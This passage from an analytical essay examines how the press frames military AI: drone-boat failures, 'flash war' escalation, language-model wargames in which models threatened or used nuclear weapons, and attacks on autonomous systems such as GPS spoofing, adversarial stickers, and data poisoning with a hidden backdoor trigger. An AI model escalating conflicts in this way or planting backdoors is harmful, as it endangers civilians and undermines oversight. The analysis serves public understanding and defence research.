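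Calls from 2017 and 2018 had been much harsher about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. One described its "crippling fragility," and several told applicants not to use it. The tone had changed by 2020, when one call cited the "success of autonomous cars on US roads" as evidence for machine learning, although such cars had not moved beyond limited trials. The same call conceded that tiny changes in conditions could easily defeat deep learning, a flaw that had become a subject for research.

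Widder and colleagues see this as a way of drawing universities into military work. A less suspicious reading is that any call for research has to name an unsolved problem. The earlier bans also show that officials sometimes treated a flaw as a reason to avoid a technology. Widder and colleagues chose documents for interpretation, so they cannot say how common the caveat is. Their study still helps explain press coverage, because a trade reporter who repeats the wording of such a call also passes on the idea that unreliability is a temporary problem that more research will solve.

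### Failed trials in 2025

In July 2025, during a Navy test off California, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials worked on its software, another uncrewed boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and published the story on August 20. The boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. DefenseScoop was the first to report that accident.

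A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. Reuters did not report that L3Harris had caused either accident, and the company said it stood by its product's safety. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described the footage for shipping readers and relied on Reuters for the cause.

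In November, attention moved to Anduril when The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) described a Navy exercise held that May with 30 drone boats. Boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their instructions and stopped in the water, creating a hazard for other vessels. According to a passage reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, crews towed them through the night and finished at nine in the morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report that someone could have died.

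Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* appeared the next day. Two of the company's Altius drones had crashed that month in tests at Eglin Air Force Base, one after falling 8,000 feet. On the day of the tests, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million. A smaller Anduril drone, the Ghost, had struggled with Russian jamming in Ukraine, and a later model spun out of control near soldiers in Germany.

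These stories group several kinds of failure together. The stalled boats are directly relevant to the reliability of autonomous systems because Lattice is autonomy software. But Anduril blamed the crash in Germany on a rotor. The coverage also included engine damage to an experimental jet, which The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* attributed to a nail, a hazard for piloted aircraft as well.

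Anduril told Reuters that the crashes were "isolated examples" from hundreds of tests. In an essay that Chomsky summarizes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company admitted that "we do fail … a lot" and said it runs thousands of tests a year. Among its examples of quick repairs was an Altius launch tube that recoiled dangerously because of a software fault. Engineers stopped the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew two days later. Anduril also argued that an "85 percent solution" in soldiers' hands is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late, which belongs to the race frame.

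Anduril's numbers do not establish that its drones are reliable. Testing until something breaks is a sensible way to develop a drone, and an engineer who never sees a failure is probably not testing hard enough, but readers also need to know how often the drones fail. The company told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not say how those flights went. Even if none of them had failed, the shortcut from the testing example would rule out only a failure rate worse than about one in 670 hours. Reuters could not find out how many flights had failed either, so readers had some alarming crashes and some large totals but no failure rate. If new software makes an old crash less relevant, it also makes earlier successful flights weaker evidence of reliability.

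Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, blamed the coverage on older contractors "fighting dirty." *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) reported the accusation but gave no evidence that rivals had supplied the stories. Reuters said it had interviewed more than a dozen people, including former Anduril staff and military officials. Albergotti thought a company whose worst problem is failed tests is "doing very well." The Daily Wire went further and treated the crashes as signs of healthy development.

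The Navy kept buying drone vessels after the collision. Saronic had not announced a major contract when Reuters reported the collision in August 2025, but by June 2026 it had one worth more than $400 million for its Corsair boat, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026). That month a Saronic boat picked up a helicopter crew from the sea, apparently the first rescue of its kind, according to Novelly (2026) in *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*. In September the Navy ordered 30 larger drone ships, and Trevithick (2026) noted its persistent struggles in this area in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*. A month later the first medium-sized drone ship was on deployment, according to Seck (2026) in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one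 deploys*.

The orders suggest that reports of failure did not stop the Navy from buying drone boats, though the reports may have affected which companies won contracts or how officials tested the boats. The rescue was good news for Saronic, but a single success or collision is not a good measure of reliability.

Reports of the failures also continued to circulate. In June 2026, *AI Weapons Malfunctions and Escalation Risks at Anduril* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, listed the stalled boats and a fire caused by an interceptor. It added that Anduril's promotion of its weapons raised the risk of conflict with China, a different kind of danger from a software fault.

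### Whether every danger is fixable

Journalists who use the reliability frame usually imply that more testing would solve the problem, which is often true. The frame therefore appeals to people who disagree about almost everything else, since critics can use it to ask for a delay and manufacturers can use it to ask for another contract. The directive already required extensive testing when Scharre wrote his report, so officials could also agree with much of it without changing policy.

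The specialists were less optimistic. Perrow thought that trying harder would not be enough for some systems, and that society would have to accept the risk, redesign them completely or shut them down. Hawley doubted that people could reliably supervise a complex automated system, because they are bad at staying alert through long stretches when nothing happens. Scharre wrote in a footnote that the Army had corrected the problems behind the Patriot shootdowns, but a year later Hawley wrote that it had not fully corrected many of them. The Army had taught crews to question the computer but had not lengthened their training much.

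The Popular Science reporter who interviewed Dahm raised another objection. Engineers were trying to make machines more capable while keeping them under control, and Dahm worried mainly that they would fail to make the machines more capable. But if they succeeded at that and failed to keep control, people could hand over one important job after another, each for a sensible reason, until they no longer understood or controlled the result. Better performance makes this more likely, because people only trust reliable machines with important jobs.

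An argument based on unreliability also stops applying once the machine becomes reliable. This limits Anthropic's argument in 2026 that its models were not yet dependable enough for fully autonomous weapons. People who believe that a machine should never decide to kill, as most opponents in the 2020 Ipsos poll did, would object just as strongly to a perfectly reliable one. Scharre left such moral questions out of his report to concentrate on safety.

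Even safety is hard to define as the absence of malfunctions. Scharre imagined an armed drone patrolling during a crisis, before any war has begun. The drone correctly identifies an enemy radar and destroys it, which engineers would have recorded as a success on a test range, but its commander did not want to attack anything that day.

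## Escalation and the fear of accidental war

An autonomous weapon can do exactly what its designers intended and still start a war, as Scharre's imagined patrol drone might have. Writers who use the escalation frame worry most about two such weapons on opposite sides triggering each other, and often compare the danger to a stock market crash.

### From the flash crash to "flash war"

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent of its value in a few minutes. US regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to an automated program that completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale, and prices fell further. Others have since disputed parts of this account. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers pointed to several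 causes. They broadly agree, though, that automated trading made the crash worse.

The comparison with war reached the press within months. In the Popular Science feature on "the Terminator scenario," the technology ethicist Patrick Lin warned that fast computers might "crash the stock market or potentially launch wars." He gave this as an example of "the Terminator risk," which tied the idea to the runaway frame early on, although the computers he described did not rebel.

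In his 2016 report on accidents, Scharre contrasted war with financial markets, where regulators introduced circuit breakers after the 2010 flash crash to halt trading when a price falls too quickly. These tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. In war, Scharre wrote, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out.'" *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, Markoff's 2016 New York Times story about the report, opened instead with design failures, hacking and spoofing.

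The catchier phrase "flash war" helped spread the fear of accidental escalation. In an essay for Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre warned that "a flash war would be downright disastrous." Two months later Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers, opened an article in a National Defense University journal with an imaginary "flash war" in which the United States and China exchange nuclear strikes, although neither has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has since applied the flash crash comparison to software that only advises commanders.

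A market is an imperfect model for a war. Trading programs can react to one another in fractions of a second, while a ship or a missile needs minutes or hours to arrive. Trading programs also interact all day, whereas the machines of rival militaries seldom meet, so there are fewer chances for something to go wrong and fewer for engineers to learn how the machines interact. And the Dow recovered most of its losses on the afternoon of the 2010 flash crash, while the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

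### How two machines could start a fight

Suppose two rival countries patrol the same strait with armed drone boats. Each government has approved sensible self-defense rules for its boats and kept them secret.

| Time | What happens | How the other boat's software classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A northern boat approaches a southern boat to identify it | Possible attack |
| 5 seconds | The southern boat turns on the radar that aims its gun | Preparation to fire |
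| 8 seconds | The northern boat jams the radar and calls for two more boats | Electronic attack by a growing force |
| 15 seconds | The southern boat fires a warning shot | Attack |
| 16 seconds | The northern boat fires back and sinks the southern boat | None, since the boat is gone |

Duty officers on shore learn of the encounter four minutes later. Each has a log in which the other side became hostile first.

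Neither country's engineers made a coding error. They could have tested their own boats for years without finding the problem, because it appears only when the two sets of rules interact. The warning shot is a particular weakness because it depends on the other side understanding it. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in which an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot interpret a warning shot and the misunderstanding contributes to a war.

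Putting a person in charge of each boat would help only if that person had time to act. Soldiers who operate C-RAM, an Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, may have as little as half a second to override it, according to Popular Science. Requiring boats to wait ten minutes before firing would stop the sequence in the strait. But a boat that waits during a real attack may not survive, so a government that expects a surprise attack will be reluctant to adopt such a rule.

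The sequence ends with one sunken drone, and turning that into a war would take further decisions, most of them probably by people. The United States and Iran avoided war after a deadlier incident in 1988, when a US Navy cruiser in the Persian Gulf shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Popular Science, the crew had trusted a computer over conflicting evidence. The argument that a flash war could happen is therefore strongest where leaders have only minutes to respond, or where machines control so many weapons that the first exchange is already a major battle.

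Strategists distinguish three kinds of escalation by what people intended. In *deliberate* escalation, a leader means to cross a line that matters to the enemy. In *inadvertent* escalation, someone acts on purpose without realizing that the enemy will see the action as crossing a line. In *accidental* escalation, nobody in authority intended the action at all. An order from the southern government for its boats to sink intruders would have been deliberate escalation. The warning shot was inadvertent escalation, and a software fault that fired the gun would have been accidental escalation. Deterrence may prevent the first kind, better communication the second, and better testing the third.

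The Pentagon takes the last two seriously. *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership*, which Kahn wrote before the 2023 update, describes the autonomy directive as a way to reduce accidents, including any that might lead to "unintended conflict or inadvertent escalation." CNA's 2018 report found little real risk in the concerns commonly raised in the media and at international meetings, but it doesn't settle the matter because it measured risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire, not by whether a war starts.

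### Games with people and with language models

No flash war has ever happened, so researchers study the danger with games. RAND ran one of the few in which human players commanded autonomous forces. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes the game, which was set in a future crisis in East Asia involving the United States, China and their neighbors. The speed of the players' autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their machines had in order to show resolve, a signal that an opponent could easily misread. The game was exploratory, and its organizers had to assume how future machines would behave. It shows how such escalation might happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often it would.

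Later researchers mostly used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to play the leaders. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries for two simulated weeks. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) later described the models in the study as "eager to escalate." That phrase attributes a motive to the models, but sudden escalation with no clear pattern is poor evidence of one.

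Max Lamparth and colleagues added a human comparison that year by giving an imaginary US–China crisis without nuclear options to 214 national security experts and to language models. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, calls the responses "significantly more aggressive than human participants." Payne's wording omits the "can," so a reader who saw only that version would expect models to be more aggressive every time.

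### The meaning of 95 percent

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most widely reported simulations. He had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

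Each model played 14 roles, 12 against the other models and two against itself. Payne's percentages work out to these counts:

| Model | Made nuclear threats or preparations | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
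| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Tactical weapons are the smaller ones meant for a battlefield, while strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland.

Two different results were both 95 percent, which confused the coverage. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the figure for nuclear threats and preparations and added that actual use was less common, but later quoted Payne as saying that 95 percent of games "saw tactical nuclear use." Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported the figure for tactical use.

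In the 21 games, 41 of the 42 AI players made nuclear threats or preparations, so both sides did so in 20 games. Thirty-two players used tactical nuclear weapons, which is consistent with at least one side using them in 20 games. The rate of use was therefore 95 percent of games but 76 percent of players, and a still smaller share of decisions. Tom's Guide's *We're doomed* said in its headline that AIs launch nuclear weapons "95% of the time," which suggests a strike at almost every opportunity.

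Tom's Hardware also said in its headline that the models had launched strategic strikes three times. Only Gemini did so by choice. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another. The simulation turned both choices into all-out war, under a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. The reporters' mistake is understandable, since Payne wrote in some of his own footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

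Axios erred in the other direction, reporting that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. That figure covers every nuclear-level action, including threats. After tactical nuclear use or worse, the rate was 18 percent.

Payne and his university were themselves responsible for some of the drama. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) announced the study with a pun on WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. The university illustrated its release with a ruined city and a burning globe above a robotic hand. Payne was more measured when he told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos."

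None of these headlines mentioned that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often when it faced a deadline, which may be the study's most useful result. It used them in all eight of the roles it played with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. A tester who tried only the open-ended scenarios would have thought the model cautious. Payne admits that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation.

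Payne's rules could explain much of the violence. Every game had a winner, the scenarios gave one side a leader who was inclined to take risks, and accidents, which occurred in 86 percent of games, could only worsen the conflict. But the models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, even when they were losing.

### Changing the game

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an essay for War on the Rocks, the analysts League and Dawson (2026) tested whether the rules of a simulated crisis affected escalation. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers run by AI players, which set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The players demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war, and they avoided it again when League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The dispute led to nuclear strikes only when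 that side was given the explicit objective of settling it on its own terms.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had offered another explanation in the same publication, arguing that language models are trained on much more writing about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson say they did too few runs to tell which explanation is right. Both could be, since an order to win may bring out habits a model learned from books on nuclear strategy.

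The largest study so far found far less nuclear use than Payne did. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them crises in which a country must decide how far to escalate. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

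Both studies included GPT-5.2, so differences between models do not explain the whole gap. Part of it arises because each game gave the players many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players acting on each. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 48 percent of games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules and from the momentum of a crisis that has already turned violent, which a single question cannot reproduce.

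The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs of a crisis prompt only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some governments threaten nuclear use earlier than others. They had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more consistent or more restrained. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject because it promotes a language model to military planners.

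A common objection to all of these studies is that no government has deployed a system like the simulated president or put a chatbot in charge of a nuclear arsenal. A model set up for real staff work would also have different instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues accept this and recommend testing each such system separately. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that a model might influence an officer who asks it for options. A model that suggests a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, and something else when asked again, could do harm without controlling a weapon.

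The simulations are also poor evidence about flash war, in which nobody intends the result or has time to think. In the games with language models, players escalated mostly on purpose, one turn at a time, and had as long as they needed to think. Only the RAND game tested the danger of flash war directly, and it is the oldest of the studies.

### Nuclear command

Commentators have proposed giving a machine the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but governments have shown almost no interest. Erskine and Miller list governments' assurances that people will keep control of that decision. Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to "maintain human control." In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sixty-one countries had supported a similar statement at a summit in Seoul that September. According to Jensen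 and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made such a commitment in some form.

Most writers who cover nuclear command now focus on what these promises leave out. Slovic and Lin's *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, rejects the runaway-AI frame and argues that current AI could speed up an escalating crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards."

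On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve many more, and reported a malfunction. He was right; the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Scharre uses the incident to argue for keeping people involved, but admits that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

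Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a government could replace everyone in his position with software and still keep its promise that a person will make the final decision. The American pledge is broader than most because it requires a person for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. The protection this offers depends on what officials count as critical.

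Even a president who makes the final decision may have little to go on beyond a computer's conclusion. Erskine and Miller doubt that a leader could check that conclusion in a crisis, and point out that people tend to trust computer-generated advice. They also expect more than one "loop," since each of the 18 US intelligence organizations, which often cooperate badly, could bring its own AI system and its own answer. Disagreement between those systems would be confusing, but it might also give a president reason not to rely on any of them.

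### The case that machines could calm a crisis

The opposing argument starts from the same shortage of time. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a reported launch, and officers need six to check the sensors. Software that checked them in two minutes would double the time left for thinking, from four minutes to eight. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, an opinion piece, argues that AI could help leaders understand how a conflict might escalate, but that they "cannot cede to a computer the decision" to use nuclear weapons. Another contributor to Erskine and Miller's edited collection suggests that advisory systems could make up for tired or emotional commanders.

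These hopes are reasonable, but the evidence for them is as thin as the evidence for flash war. The extra four minutes help only if the software is right and the president uses them to think. Aides who get an answer sooner may simply press for a decision sooner. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their argument from two years earlier that AI in nuclear command brings both opportunities and risks.

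AI could also make a crisis more dangerous even if it has no role in the decision to launch. Better surveillance might let one country track another's mobile missiles or submarines. Erskine and Miller think this is unlikely to make a disarming first strike possible soon. But a leader who merely suspects that their country's weapons have become easy to find has a reason to use them early.

Automated retaliation is the hardest case for the promises most nuclear powers have made to keep humans in control. A leader who is sure that a machine will strike back has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, and an enemy who expects the machine to retaliate may never attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, discuss how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier experiments, as Payne summarizes them, suggest that threats backed by automated systems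 may be more believable because people have less control over carrying them out. A government that wants its threats believed therefore has a reason to give up human control, and then nobody could stop a false alarm like Petrov's from triggering a strike.

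## How enemies could fool or take over autonomous systems

Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the false alarm that Petrov rejected in 1983, but an enemy could also cause a false alarm on purpose. Writers who use the exploitation frame worry about an opponent who studies a machine and then gives it a signal, picture or text that it will mishandle. News stories mostly describe four kinds of attack, and the evidence for them varies widely.

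| Attack | What the enemy does | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming and false navigation signals | Drowns out a radio signal or imitates it | Combat, including daily jamming in Ukraine |
| Deceptive inputs | Changes what a sensor detects so that software misidentifies it | Laboratory tests and one famous exercise |
| Corrupted training data | Slips misleading examples into the material a program learns from | Laboratory research |
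| Hidden text | Plants instructions in a document that a language model will read | Demonstrations on commercial products |

### The drone that landed in Iran

In early December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that the CIA used for surveillance, and showed it on state television, apparently almost intact. A week later, *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* in The Christian Science Monitor reported an unnamed engineer's account of the capture. The engineer said Iranian specialists had first jammed the drone's link to its operators, which forced it onto autopilot. They had then sent false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. According to the engineer, the two sites had almost the same altitude, and a difference of a few meters had damaged the drone's underside.

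A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a millionth of a second, so a false signal that seems to arrive a millionth of a second late makes that satellite look about 300 meters farther away. The real signals are very weak at the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Military receivers can also use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate.

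American officials blamed a fault in the drone. ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011) reported that, before Iran displayed the drone, a senior military official said there was no sign of jamming or a cyberattack and the military was treating the loss as "strictly a malfunctioning drone." After the engineer's account came out, another official told the Associated Press, "The Iranians had nothing to do with it."

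Outside experts disagreed about whether Iran could have redirected the drone this way. A former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told the Monitor that it was "certainly possible." Ted Beneigh, a drone expert at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told the Associated Press that it was "highly unlikely," because the RQ-170 would have used military signals with classified codes. Some engineers said the drone navigated mainly with inertial sensors, which track its own movements and need no outside signal. In *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011), published on Lawfare, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith also doubted the story. Wired called the feat "way harder to do than the Iranian boast suggests" but not implausible, in a passage preserved on the UT Radionavigation Lab's *WIRED* (2011) page.

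The public evidence does not settle the question. Both governments had an obvious interest in their own version, and both versions rest largely on unnamed sources. The drone's good condition seems to favor Iran's account, but ABC had reported before the broadcast that a malfunctioning drone might come down largely intact, depending on how it glided. The first step, jamming the link, is easier to believe. An apparent Air Force advisory report from that April warned that even an "unsophisticated adversary" could build a simple GPS jammer, and called communications links a primary target.

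Some details changed as the story spread. Breaking Defense's *Did Cyberattack Bring Down the Beast of Kandahar* (2011) reported that Iranian engineers had allegedly hacked into the drone's control systems, but the engineer had told the Monitor that the method worked "without having to crack the remote-control signals." The difference matters for fixing the problem, because better encryption of the control link would not stop a false navigation signal. Breaking Defense did add the caution "if such claims are true," and it disclosed that a retired general it asked for comment was one of its contributors.

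Better evidence about false GPS signals came six months later, on June 19, 2012, when a University of Texas team used them to take over a civilian drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico (*Drone Hack*, GPS World). The Department of Homeland Security had invited the researchers to try. Todd Humphreys, who led the team, told Congress the following month that there was "no quick, easy, and cheap fix." In his testimony, *Taking It to the House* (Humphreys, 2012), he recommended that civilian drones over 18 pounds, except those flown for recreation, carry navigation systems that resist false signals. The test used a civilian drone and unencrypted civilian GPS, so it couldn't show what had happened to the RQ-170.

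The Monitor also mentioned two $47 million contracts for a "navigation warfare" system to help aircraft and missiles cope with such attacks. The Air Force had awarded them in late September 2011, about two months before it lost the drone. Because the article was about the drone's capture, readers could easily assume that the capture had prompted the contracts.

### Jamming as an argument for autonomy

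If the Iranian engineer was right, the RQ-170 became vulnerable when it lost contact with its operators and had to rely on its autopilot. But engineers have responded to jamming in Ukraine by letting drones do more on their own.

A small attack drone usually needs a pilot who watches its video and steers it all the way to the target. When Russia attacked the Kharkiv region in May 2024, its jamming cut off the video from Ukrainian reconnaissance drones along the front, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies European security. Ukraine hoped AI would help it overcome the jamming.

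The most common solution to signal loss is to automate only the end of the flight. A pilot flies most of the way and picks a target, then software steers the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 meters by tracking the target on camera. At 100 kilometers an hour, that takes about 4 to 36 seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) called this limited autonomy "a huge improvement" over drones that crash when they lose their signal, but reported that it was still rare. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, could confirm AI guidance in only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine put on contract in 2024, or about 0.5 percent.

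Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise reported that drones with machine learning still needed a person to identify targets and help them adapt to new conditions. Bondar (2026) has since examined Russia's work on autonomous drones in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

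Jamming is a problem for those who want a person to approve every attack, because that person usually needs a radio link, which the enemy can cut. The link that serves as the safeguard in the runaway frame is the weak point in the exploitation frame. Experience in Ukraine is strong evidence for letting a drone finish an attack that a pilot has begun. The Pentagon would class such a drone as semi-autonomous.

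Jamming is weaker evidence for letting drones choose their own targets than for letting them steer themselves for half a minute. A drone that loses its link ten kilometers out may have to search for a target because the one its pilot saw has moved, and that takes much more autonomy than brief steering. There are also other ways to beat a jammer. Both sides fly drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. An article that moves directly from jamming to the need for drones to make their own decisions omits both the extra autonomy involved and these alternatives.

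### Fooling the software that identifies targets

A drone that steers by camera can finish its flight without a radio, but the enemy can change what the camera sees. Engineers train image software on many labeled pictures until it finds patterns that separate, for example, tanks from buses. These patterns may be nothing like the ones a person would use.

Suppose a program adds up evidence from 100,000 pixels and reports a tank whenever the total is above 500 points. A picture of a real tank scores 900. An attacker who knows how the program weighs each pixel could change every pixel just enough to take a hundredth of a point off the total. Together, the changes would lower the total by 1,000 points, and the program would no longer report a tank, though a person might see no difference between the two pictures.

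An enemy can seldom edit the images inside a drone, so the military worries more about objects that can fool the drone's software when placed in front of its camera. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes Matt Turek, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on a sticker that could make software "misclassify that tank as a school bus." DARPA (2019) used a civilian example when it launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a program to defend against such tricks. Researchers had altered a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

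The best-known military story involved much cruder methods. Paul Scharre tells it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retold it before the book came out. DARPA's Squad X program was developing a detector to spot people approaching a squad. Engineers trained it for six days on Marines walking around, then on the seventh challenged the Marines to touch the robot carrying it without being noticed. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that the detector missed all eight Marines, although "you could hear them giggling the whole time."

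The Marines didn't need to know anything about the software to fool it. It had learned what walking people looked like, so it missed the Marines when they no longer looked that way. Researchers call such a mismatch between training and use *distributional shift*, and it can happen with no enemy present. The same detector might miss a refugee carrying a mattress, for example. The test therefore fits the reliability frame nearly as well, but Scharre gave a good reason for treating it as a military problem, which is that an enemy will keep looking for whatever the engineers left out.

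The story spread after a journalist posted the page from the book on Twitter on January 18, 2023, and news coverage made the detector sound more impressive. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) presented an experimental device as security cameras, as Task & Purpose had, and Business Insider wrote of "state-of-the-art robots used by the Pentagon." Scharre told Task & Purpose that the results did not reflect what AI could do in 2023. A single day with eight Marines was also too small a trial to measure how well the detector worked, though it was a good way to find what the engineers had overlooked.

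DARPA was more cautious than many of the people who wrote about its work. Turek said in March 2024 that the deception program had built "state-of-the-art defenses," and DARPA passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office as the program wound down. A year later, DARPA was promoting a successor, SABER, which pays teams to attack military AI in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* page states that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks on a battlefield "remain largely unknown." According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers in earlier tests mostly had complete control of the data and access to the software's inner workings. An enemy would rarely have either, and would also have to cope with dust, distance and bad angles.

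So DARPA had paid for defenses without knowing how well the attacks worked in the field. That was better than waiting for a successful attack in a war, but it meant nobody could say how much safer the first program had made anyone.

### Corrupted training data

An enemy could also interfere while the software is being trained. Suppose engineers collect 20,000 photographs of military vehicles, and an enemy adds 50 pictures of missile launchers with a yellow stripe, all labeled as fuel trucks. The finished program might recognize ordinary launchers but report a fuel truck whenever the stripe appears. Researchers call this data poisoning, and they call a hidden trigger like the stripe a backdoor.

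Data poisoning undermines the usual reason for trusting tests. Even 30,000 flights without an error do not show how a system will respond to a vehicle with a yellow stripe if no vehicle in the trial had one. An enemy can also choose to use a backdoor when it matters most, whereas a natural fault turns up by chance.

The public evidence for poisoned military systems is the thinnest of the four. SABER's page lists poisoning among the "theoretical" risks that researchers have confirmed. A successful attack would be hard to notice, and governments would probably keep it secret, so the lack of examples is only mildly reassuring. CNAS (2026) listed poisoned data and backdoors among the things enemies "could" do, and added that they could leave false information, "like cognitive land mines," where an AI system would find it.

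Some American writers treat weaknesses that are alarming in American drones as opportunities when they appear in an adversary's systems. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, proposes corrupting the training data of adversaries such as China and Russia, within the laws of war. An earlier U.S. Naval Institute article explained how the Navy could deceive Chinese algorithms that look for its ships.

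### Hidden text in military chatbots

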